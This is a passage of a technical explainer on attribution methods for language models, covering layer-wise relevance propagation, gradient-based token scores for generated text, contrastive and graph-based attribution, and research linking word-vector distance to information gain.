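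Arras and colleagues argue that this still accounts for the gate, because the gate already set the size of the product in the forward pass, and that size determines how much relevance the product receives. The memory cell from the first section added 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of old memory to 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 of new content. If the cell has a relevance of 1, the old memory gets 0.72/0.62 = 1.16 and the new content gets −0.16. With an input gate of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the new content would get only −0.014.

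The argument accounts for how far the gate was open, but not for which words opened it. The gate gets zero relevance, so none flows back to the words that set its value. A word that affected the prediction only by closing a gate on an earlier word would get no relevance. Other researchers proposed rules that give the gate a share of the relevance, but these did worse in the 2019 tests, which used word deletion and simple arithmetic.

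LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input only if it uses the rule above with $\epsilon = 0$ and the network's only non-linear parts are max pooling and ReLU. Max pooling keeps the largest of several values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When going back through a function, gradient × input uses the function's slope, while LRP in effect uses the ratio of output to input. For a positive number entering a ReLU, both are 1. For tanh at an input of 3, the slope is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33. An LSTM contains tanh, sigmoid and products, so the two methods give different scores.

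Arras and colleagues showed the difference in 2017 by ranking every word in the treebank's test sentences by its score for the class "very positive". Squared gradients put "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" in the top ten, along with "milestone" and "insight". Their lowest-ranked words were mostly function words such as "into" and "that". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm", "gorgeous" and "excellent", and its bottom ten included "wrong", "forgettable" and "nonsense".

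The gradient list mixes words of praise with words of criticism because squaring the gradient discards its sign. The LRP list makes more sense to a reader, but that is weak evidence that it shows what the network used. "Wall" was in the top ten of both lists, which may be because the scores are wrong or because the network learned to use that word.

LRP also gives the same negating word different scores in different contexts. In the 2019 study, Arras and colleagues averaged the word scores over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation turned a positive word negative. With the predicted negative class as the target, the negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. In phrases such as "very good", both words supported the positive class, with averages of 1.1 and 4.5. The scores still don't show how the two words interact, but they do show which way each word pushed the prediction.

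LRP helps to explain the network's mistakes. The network classified "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, and LRP showed that "never" had contributed almost nothing to that result. In "never engages us", "never" did affect the classification. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed it in the first phrase.

### From gates to attention

BERT and most of today's large language models are Transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, the network uses a softmax to compute weights between 0 and 1 for the tokens it can draw on, then multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by its weight and adds up the results. An attention weight multiplies a signal as a gate does, so LRP again needs a rule for products.

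*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main ways to divide relevance between an attention weight and the signal it multiplies. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating attention weights as constants, which applies the LSTM gate rule to attention. AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, gives half the relevance to the weight and half to the signal. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the vectors that produced the weight, so words can get credit for directing attention, which the gate rule doesn't allow. An equal split had done badly in the 2019 tests on LSTMs.

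Both versions need only one forward and one backward pass. The 2025 paper proves that a program can compute either one as gradient × input after small changes to the network that don't affect its outputs. For a product $z_a z_b$, the program splits the value into two equal halves and treats one half as a constant. This keeps the value the same but halves the gradient, which produces the equal split. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that the software already records for computing gradients, so the method doesn't depend on the type of model.

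Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences from real text in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The verb's subject should score high. The table gives the share of correctly predicted cases in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
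| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Gradient, without sign | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

On the Llama models, AttnLRP did far better than both gradient methods. On BERT-base the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP, and on GPT-2 small the older rule did slightly better. Gradient × input was no better than chance on GPT-2 small, so restoring the sign does not by itself make a score reliable. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. The test also assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form uses the subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

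*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer writes a calculation. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The output and the gradients are the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier versions of LRP, arguing that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical explanations.

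You et al. also compared each method's token scores for a BERT model with the effect of hiding one token at a time. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights. On longer film reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets, even though its scores add up correctly. This property, called completeness, therefore does not guarantee that the right words get high scores.

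These results favour the older rule for BERT, while the verb test favoured AttnLRP. The two studies used different tasks and different standards of correctness. Hiding one token at a time also has a weakness, shown by the "not good" example, because each word's effect depends on the words that remain.

Researchers now use AttnLRP on much larger inputs. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models' mistakes on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and software tool use. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and explained the difference between its score and that of a better alternative. They accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path. Only about a fifth of 926 failures met their conditions, and AttnLRP's scores were informative for only some of these. *Mitigating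 Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model is producing its answer, to try to reduce false statements.

Jurafsky, who co-developed the 2015 measures, has since worked on an alternative that learns its scores by experiment. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores to rank a model's internal components, such as its attention heads. Each training step leaves a random number of the top-ranked components unchanged and largely replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to better preserve the model's original answer. The first adjustment is equivalent to a form of gradient × input, and further training corrects it using the measured effects of the replacements.

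The method leads a public benchmark for locating the components responsible for a model's behaviour, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. In the team's own tests on that benchmark, it also beat gradient × input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP. However, it needs a training run for each task, while a gradient score needs one backward pass. On the benchmark, it ranks components over a whole set of prompts instead of scoring the words of one sentence.

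## How are gradient scores computed for models that write text?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification with one class for every token in the vocabulary, so a user can compute gradient scores the same way as for a sentiment classifier. The input at each step includes the prompt and the tokens already written, so each new token has gradient scores for all of them. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 20, the scores form a table with 20 rows, the first with 100 entries and the last with 119.

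### The autoencoder experiment

Li and colleagues drew heatmaps of this kind in the 2016 version of their study. Their sequence-to-sequence model read a sentence into one vector and then wrote the sentence out again. The four million training sentences came from a machine translation corpus and averaged 22.5 words. For each word the model wrote, they computed derivatives for every earlier word in the source sentence and the copy so far, and averaged them over the 1,000 numbers in each word vector. Copying is a convenient first test because we know which source word each output word should come from.

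The gradient scores were mostly higher for the relevant source words. When the model was about to write "hate", the source words around "hate" had a stronger effect, and the same was true for "movie" and "plot". This pattern weakened as the model wrote more of the copy. When it reached "boring", the words "plot" and "is", which it had just written, scored higher than "boring" in the source. Li and colleagues concluded that the model was relying less on the source and more on which words usually follow one another.

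Vanishing gradients may explain part of the fading, because each new word adds a step between the source and the next prediction. Li and colleagues also do not report how often the highest-scoring source word was correct.

### Logit, probability or the whole distribution

A user of a large language model first has to pick which output token to explain. If the model answers a sentiment question with the single word "Negative", the choice is easy. In a longer answer, the interesting token may be a name or a number in the middle of a sentence.

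The next choice is whether to take the gradient of the token's class score, or logit, or of its log-probability. The log-probability is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient, like that of the loss, contrasts the token with the alternatives and shrinks when the model is confident. Log-probability suits long answers because the values for successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, while a sum of logits has no such meaning. However, the tokens the model was unsure about tend to dominate the sum of log-probabilities.

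*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining the whole distribution over next tokens, without a target token. One of its scores measures how strongly each input token affects the length of the final hidden state. Doubling that length doubles every logit, which makes the distribution more peaked, so the score shows which tokens control the model's confidence. Another score uses the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state alters the distribution most. Each score takes one backward pass to compute.

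They tested these scores on six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, using English passages whose last word depends on distant clues and German passages with English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the average fall in the correct token's log-probability. For Llama 3.2 1B on the English passages, the fall was 0.26 with randomly chosen tokens, 1.28 with gradient × input, 1.30 with the plain gradient of the logit and 1.32 with either of the new scores. A fall of 1.30 makes the correct token less than a third as probable.

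The plain gradient did much better than random choice in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It beat gradient × input in six and lost to it in the other six. The better of the two new scores significantly beat both gradient × input and integrated gradients in ten of the twelve, although its lead over the plain gradient was often small. The clearest exception was the translation task on Gemma 3 4B, where integrated gradients did best. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most.

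### Contrasting a token with an alternative

A logit gradient combines all the reasons a model predicts a token. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

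Their remedy is to differentiate the difference between two outputs, one for the written token $y_t$ and one for an alternative $y_f$:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t) - q(y_f)\big)$$

The dot product of $g^*(x_i)$ with the word vector gives a contrastive version of gradient × input. It equals the ordinary score for one token minus the ordinary score for the other. Suppose the scores are as follows:

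| Input word | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| "dog" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "from" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The large score for "from" cancels because the word supports both verbs, so "dog" stands out. The result depends on the alternative verb, and when Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" became important.

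They checked the scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word that determines the correct choice, "teenagers", should score high. Ordinary scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo did not always beat random ones. Contrastive scores did in most cases, and their advantage over ordinary scores generally grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

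The explanations helped people modestly. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with contrastive gradient × input.

### Grad-ELLM

Attention gives a language model another set of numbers to combine with the gradient. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) present in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, multiplies the two. When the model predicts a token, each attention layer adds up the vectors $v_i$ of the earlier tokens, weighted by $\lambda_i$, to get an output $o$. Grad-ELLM takes the derivative of the next token's logit, $z_y$, with respect to each number, or channel, in that output:

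$$w_c = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial o_c}, \qquad H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The channel weight $w_c$ measures how much channel $c$ matters to the logit, and the token weight $\lambda_i$ measures how much of token $i$ the layer lets in. Suppose the channel weights are 2 and −1. A token with vector (0.5, 0.2) and weight 0.6 scores 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.48. A token with vector (0.1, 0.6) and weight 0.3 gets 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.12. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so the score cannot show which words counted against the prediction.

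Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with a flatter version so that more tokens get a noticeable score, then combine the scores from several layers. In the deeper layers, the vector at a token's position contains information from other tokens, so a high score there may partly reflect the importance of a neighbouring token.

Their second contribution is a fairer test. An existing pair of measures treats each score as a probability between 0 and 1. The sufficiency measure keeps each word vector with that probability and blanks the rest, and the comprehensiveness measure blanks each word vector with that probability. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the damaged and the original input, and $\Delta_0$ the same distance when every word is blank. Then

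$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher values are better for both measures, but the comparison is flawed because a method that gives generally high scores keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and the plain gradient kept 21. Random scores therefore got a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for the gradient, even though they contain no information about the model.

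Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that the average matches a target. Take the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, whose average is about 0.28. To keep 42.5% of the words on average, we take square roots, which gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarize each method by the area under its curve.

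They ran the test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of film reviews, a set of yes/no questions and two open-ended writing tasks. For the writing tasks, they tested every fifth generated token and averaged the results. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
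| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness on both models, but the plain gradient has better sufficiency. On Mistral, the plain gradient's comprehensiveness is slightly worse than that of random scores. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, its comprehensiveness was lower than that of random scores for both models, at 0.290 against 0.312 on Llama and 0.374 against 0.466 on Mistral.

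Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on one dataset. Its comprehensiveness was 2.40 on the yes/no questions, several times higher than on any other task. Its average over the other four datasets is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for attention weights. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50%, so the test barely separated good explanations from noise when it kept few words.

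### Influence through earlier reasoning

In a long answer, scores can understate how much the prompt matters, and a better score for single tokens cannot solve this. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem and writes "15 − 3 = 12", then "So she has 12 apples left". The last sentence can depend almost entirely on the line before it, so its row of scores gives little credit to the prompt, where the 15 and the 3 came from. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, describe this as intermediate tokens absorbing the credit.

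The usual method takes the rows for the tokens of interest, drops the entries for generated tokens and adds up the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) calls this row attribution. Its alternative, CAGE, keeps the entries for generated tokens and uses them to pass credit back to the prompt. CAGE can start from any method that scores single predictions.

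CAGE first replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its total, so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The reasoning step draws 0.9 of its influence from the first sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer draws 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.4 from the second and 0.5 from the reasoning step. Row attribution reports 0.1 and 0.4, so the second sentence looks four times as important. CAGE divides the reasoning step's 0.5 between the sentences in the ratio 9 to 1:

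$$0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55, \qquad 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

The first sentence now comes out ahead. For longer chains, put the normalized scores in a matrix $A$. The total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term holds direct influence, the second holds influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because a token can only depend on earlier ones.

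Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three tasks were to list some of the facts in a prompt, answer questions that take several steps, and solve word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE beat row attribution in every comparison, by an average of 11% on the facts and questions and 16% on the word problems.

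They also checked whether the scores covered all the sentences needed to solve a word problem. A sentence counted as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Coverage rose by 40% on average, but most of that gain came from methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz did not test plain gradients. The closest method they tested was integrated gradients, and CAGE raised its coverage by only about 4% on average. On Llama 3 8B, coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151, so passing credit along did not make up for poor initial scores. In the deletion test on multi-step questions, where lower is better, CAGE improved integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 on the same model. Removing sentences and recording the effect scored 0.341 even without CAGE. The test favours this method because both blank out sentences in the same way.

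The normalization also discards evidence against an answer, and it makes the prompt's total influence 1 even if the model largely ignored the prompt. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative values and the original sizes, but the totals grew uncontrollably and signs flipped as credit passed along the chain.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations with AI agents, tracing each turn back through earlier ones. When used with two attention-based scoring methods, this tracing raised the share of true source turns found on one benchmark from 18% to 87%. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring whole sentences instead of tokens when studying reasoning within a single answer. They found that a few sentences, typically those where the model plans or backtracks, have an outsized effect on what follows.

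### Beyond the local gradient

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each score and accounts for the model's reasoning without building a graph. It explains the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so a prompt word gets credit for making a reasoning step more probable even if the final answer depends only on that step.

DeltaTrace runs the model on the same fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by end-of-sequence markers. It then works backwards through the network as for a gradient, but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the derivative, which avoids the saturation problem. As with integrated gradients, the word scores add up to the full change in output, here the log-probability. They also depend on the reference prompt, which is unnatural here because it contains a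 string of end markers.

On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods in ten of thirteen deletion tests. It also found more of the relevant text than the others on tasks that hide facts among distractors. When two facts were hidden, its top-scoring 10% of tokens contained 67% of the relevant text, against 21% for AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation made for Transformers. AttnLRP was slightly ahead on questions that combine facts from several passages, with 87.5% against 85.4%. Liang and colleagues did not include the plain gradient either.

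In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) try to address the limits of linear approximation by adding second derivatives and a measure of the information lost when a token is masked. They report better faithfulness than existing methods.

All the gradient methods need access to the model's internal values, which companies don't provide if they offer their models only through an online interface. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* approximates sensitivity without this access by swapping each token for others with similar vectors. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the method samples many answers to the original and altered prompts. It scores a token by how much the two sets of answers differ beyond the variation within each set.

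## Why would an important word lie far from the average word vector?

A gradient score requires a pass through the whole network. The deviation score, which Li and colleagues proposed alongside it, needs only the word vectors at the network's input. They average the vectors of all the words in a sentence and measure how far each word lies from that average. If $e_{i,j}$ is the $j$th number in the vector of word $i$, and the sentence has $N$ words, the score for that number is

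$$\left(e_{i,j} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i'=1}^{N} e_{i',j}\right)^2$$

The heatmaps show one cell for each number, as they do for the gradient. Adding up a word's cells gives the squared distance between its vector and the average, which is a single score for the word. Suppose the vectors for "I hate the movie" have two numbers each:

| Word | Vector | Difference from the average | Squared deviations | Score |
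|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | (0.1, 0.0) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "hate" | (−0.8, 0.4) | (−0.7, 0.3) | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.58 |
| "the" | (0.0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 |
| "movie" | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.20 |

The average vector is (−0.1, 0.1), and "hate" lies furthest from it.

Li and colleagues loosely call this measure "variance". A variance is the average of the squared deviations over all the words, so it describes the whole sentence. In the table, the variance of the first number is 0.175, the average of 0.04, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.16. The deviation score leaves those four values separate, one for each word.

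Li and colleagues expected training to set apart the vectors of indicator words, which point to the answer. They drew a heatmap in which the relevant sentiment words did stand out, but they don't report how often this happens.

They name two shortcomings. The method works only when the network learns its word vectors from scratch, since vectors taken from elsewhere have positions that reflect some other task. It is also unclear how well the score shows the way neighbouring words combine. (The paper prints "it's clear", but lists the point as a shortcoming.)

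### What the score leaves out

The formula cannot show how words combine. Each word in "good, not bad" gets the same score as it does in "bad, not good", and "hate" scores the same whether we want to explain "very negative" or "very positive". Two networks with the same word vectors produce identical heatmaps for a sentence, even if all their other weights differ and they give the sentence opposite labels.

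In a two-word phrase, the average lies exactly halfway between the two vectors. If the vectors are $a$ and $b$, both words score

$$\left\lVert a - \frac{a+b}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \left\lVert b - \frac{a+b}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{4}$$

So "not" and "good" always tie in "not good", and "very" and "good" always tie in "very good", whatever the network has learned.

In longer sentences, each word pulls the average towards itself. If $m_i$ is the average of all the *other* words in the sentence, the score of word $i$ is

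$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^2 \lVert e_i - m_i\rVert^2$$

The factor in front is 0.25 for two words, 0.56 for four and 0.90 for twenty, so scores from sentences of different lengths aren't comparable. The factor is zero for a single word, so all the one-word entries in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank have a deviation score of zero, even those rated strongly positive or negative.

The formula also gives a word a high score only if its vector differs from those of its neighbours. Suppose the word vectors in "funny, charming, gorgeous, excellent film" differ in just one number, which is 1 for the four words of praise and 0 for "film". The average is 0.8, so each word of praise scores 0.04 and "film" scores 0.64, sixteen times as much. The score works best when one strong word appears among neutral ones, as in "I hate the movie".

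Another problem is that the score depends on scale, as it does for gradients in different layers. If we multiply the first number of every word vector by ten and adjust the next layer to compensate, the model's output stays the same, but the squared deviations of that number become a hundred times larger. But unlike gradient × input, the score doesn't change if we add the same constant to every word vector, because the average moves by the same amount.

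### Does training set indicator words apart?

Theory gives some support to the hypothesis that training moves indicator words away from the rest. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied a simple classifier that labels texts positive or negative. It gives each word an attention weight, adds up the weighted word vectors, and takes the dot product of the sum with a unit-length output vector $v$. The label is positive if the dot product is positive. Training changes the word vectors and the attention weights, but $v$ stays fixed.

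For each word $s$, Wu and colleagues define a signed frequency:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\text{uses in positive texts} - \text{uses in negative texts}}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

They proved that one step of training moves the word's vector along $v$ in proportion to this number:

$$E_s^{\text{new}} \approx E_s^{\text{old}} + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The result holds because the classifier starts with random vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, so it initially gives every word about the same attention and every text a score near zero. Each use of a word in a positive text then pushes the word's vector slightly along $v$, and each use in a negative text pushes it back by about the same amount. The vector's net movement therefore depends on the difference between the number of uses in positive texts and the number in negative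 texts.

Suppose a word appears 30 times in positive texts and 10 times in negative ones, among 1,000 tokens. Its signed frequency is (30 − 10)/1,000 = 0.02, so its vector moves by 0.01η in the positive direction. A word like "the" that appears 60 times in each kind of text has a signed frequency of zero, so its vector doesn't move.

We can carry this over to the deviation score if we ignore the random starting positions. Every word then lies on the line through $v$, and its score is

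$$\frac{\eta^2}{4}\,(\alpha_i - \bar\alpha)^2$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average signed frequency of the words in the sentence. If "hate" has a signed frequency of −0.02 and the other three words in "I hate the movie" have zero, the average is −0.005. The score of "hate" is then nine times that of any other word, as Li and colleagues would expect.

But the starting positions of the word vectors may matter a great deal. In this classifier, each word starts with a random vector of length about 1, so distances between words reflect little about the task until training has moved the vectors a long way. If the starting values were as small as those of Socher and colleagues, below 0.0001, the distances would mostly reflect training much sooner.

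Signed frequency also mixes how well a word predicts the label with how common it is. A word that appears three times, always in positive texts, predicts the label perfectly in that data. Its signed frequency is only 0.003, so the first step moves it about a seventh as far as it moves the word with 30 positive and 10 negative uses.

The proof gives a weak guarantee for vectors of a realistic size. It allows an error of up to $11\eta/d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a signed frequency of 0.02, this limit is smaller than the predicted movement only if the vectors have more than a trillion dimensions. The true error may be much smaller than the limit, so the experiments are more persuasive than the theorem.

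Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to convergence on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Words more common in positive reviews ended up further along $v$, and words from negative reviews lay on the opposite side. Words that leaned strongly either way also tended to get more attention. The pattern was similar in a two-layer model that the theorem doesn't cover. However, they removed common function words before training, so the experiments don't show whether words such as "the" would have stayed near the centre.

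Unlike this classifier, the networks of 2015 were recurrent, and their output weights changed during training. Most of their results also used five classes. The deviation score counts movement in every direction, while the theorem describes movement along only one. Wu and colleagues also point out that their account covers only how often words occur with each label, not how a model learns relations between words.

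### Distance as a measure of information

Other research explains why distance from an average might indicate importance even in word vectors not trained for classification. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) studies skip-gram, a widely used method that learns word vectors by predicting which words appear near a given word.

They measure how informative a word is by how much it changes the probabilities of its neighbours. Let $p(w')$ be the overall frequency of word $w'$, and $p(w'|w)$ its frequency near the word $w$. The information gain of $w$ is

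$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'|w)\,\log\frac{p(w'|w)}{p(w')}$$

Suppose only two words can appear as neighbours, each with an overall frequency of 0.5. If their frequencies near some word are 0.9 and 0.1, that word's information gain is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. If both frequencies are still 0.5 near a word, its information gain is zero. In the text that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" had an information gain of 0.04, while "stenella", a genus of dolphins, had 10.24.

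The link to distance comes from the form of the skip-gram model. It gives each word $w$ a word vector $u_w$ and each neighbour $w'$ a context vector $c_{w'}$. If training is perfect, then

$$p(w'|w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{u_w \cdot c_{w'}}$$

where $q(w')$ depends only on how frequent $w'$ is and $\nu$ is a constant. The vector $u_w$ therefore determines the whole distribution of neighbours. Oyama and colleagues assume that some vector $u_0$ likewise produces the overall distribution $p(w')$. For distributions of this form, a standard approximation says that twice the information gain equals a squared distance between the two vectors:

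$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (u_w - u_0)^T G\,(u_w - u_0)$$

The matrix $G$ is the covariance of the context vectors, so differences between word vectors matter more in directions where the context vectors vary more. Training doesn't supply $u_0$, but the average of all word vectors, weighted by word frequency, is a good substitute. A word's squared distance from this average, after a transformation by $G$ that resembles whitening (a standard way to equalize the spread of data in all directions), is therefore about twice its information gain.

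The approximation assumes that the vectors are close together, and no real model trains perfectly, so Oyama and colleagues tested it on 17 million words of text. Even the squared length of a word vector, with no average subtracted and no transformation, had a close linear relation to information gain. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.831). For the full formula, the slope should be 1, but it was 1.38 with the corpus average as the centre and 0.91 with the average of "the", "of" and "and" instead.

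The 2015 score uses the average of one sentence instead of the whole corpus, but the two averages are related. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that a plain average over a vocabulary counts every distinct word once, although "the" is more than a million times as common as "isotropy". A sentence average counts a word each time it occurs, so over many sentences common words dominate the averages, as they dominate the frequency-weighted average of the corpus. A single short sentence gives only a noisy estimate of that corpus average.

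Yokoi and colleagues found that subtracting the frequency-weighted average from a set of pretrained word vectors raised a standard measure of how well the vectors capture sentence similarity from 46.2 to 52.3. Subtracting the plain average instead lowered it to 45.2.

A more serious difference from the 2015 setting is that skip-gram vectors reflect a word's neighbours. We can infer a lot from "stenella" about the words around it, but nothing about whether a reviewer liked a film. The result of Oyama and colleagues therefore explains why distance can indicate importance in general, but it supports using distance for sentiment only if training on sentiment has a similar effect.

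### Rare words and ambiguous words

Information gain tends to be higher for rare words. Part of the difference arises because rare words often have specialized meanings, but much of it is an artefact of small samples. If a word occurs once and we count the ten words on either side, it has at most twenty observed neighbours, and every other word in the vocabulary has an observed frequency of zero near it. The measured information gain will be large even if someone inserted the word at random.

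Oyama and colleagues estimated this error by shuffling the whole text. In shuffled text, a word's neighbours are unrelated to its meaning, so any remaining information gain must come from the limited sample. They subtracted this remainder from the original information gain. Retraining the word vectors on shuffled text would have taken too long, so they corrected vector length by subtracting a low value typical of words with about the same frequency.

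They then checked whether the corrected lengths could tell proper nouns from verbs. In a random pair of one proper noun and one verb, the proper noun had the larger squared length 66% of the time before the correction and 84% after it. A harder test used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", where the more specific word should have the longer vector. When the general word was the rarer of the two, the uncorrected length was greater for the specific word only 25% of the time, well below chance. The correction raised this to 62%.

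Rare words don't always have longer vectors, though. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015) tested the effect of changing a word's frequency without changing its contexts. In a copy of Wikipedia, the experimenters replaced about half of the occurrences of a word such as "cat" with the invented word CAT_1, a quarter with CAT_2, and so on. All these words appeared in the same kinds of sentence, but the more frequent ones got longer vectors. The training method was a close relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours.

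In another experiment, they kept a word's frequency fixed and scattered some of its occurrences at random through the text. The larger the random share, the shorter the word's vector. Frequency therefore has two opposite effects on vector length. A common word gets more training, which lengthens its vector, but it usually appears in more varied contexts, which shortens it. The same two researchers had earlier found both effects in a collection of physics abstracts, where vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell (*Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson, 2015).

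This matters for the deviation score because the treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences and many of its words are rare. A rare word could score low because training has hardly moved its vector, or high because a few examples moved it a long way. The 2015 study doesn't correct for frequency, but comparing words of similar frequency, as Oyama and colleagues did, would help separate frequency from importance.

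Ambiguous words cause a related problem, since all the meanings of a word share one vector. In the physics abstracts, month names mostly appeared in conference dates and got long vectors. "June" occurred 73 times, and its vector had a length of 5.95. "May" occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb, and its vector had a length of only 2.23. Schakel and Wilson explain that different contexts pull the vector in different directions, which leaves it short.

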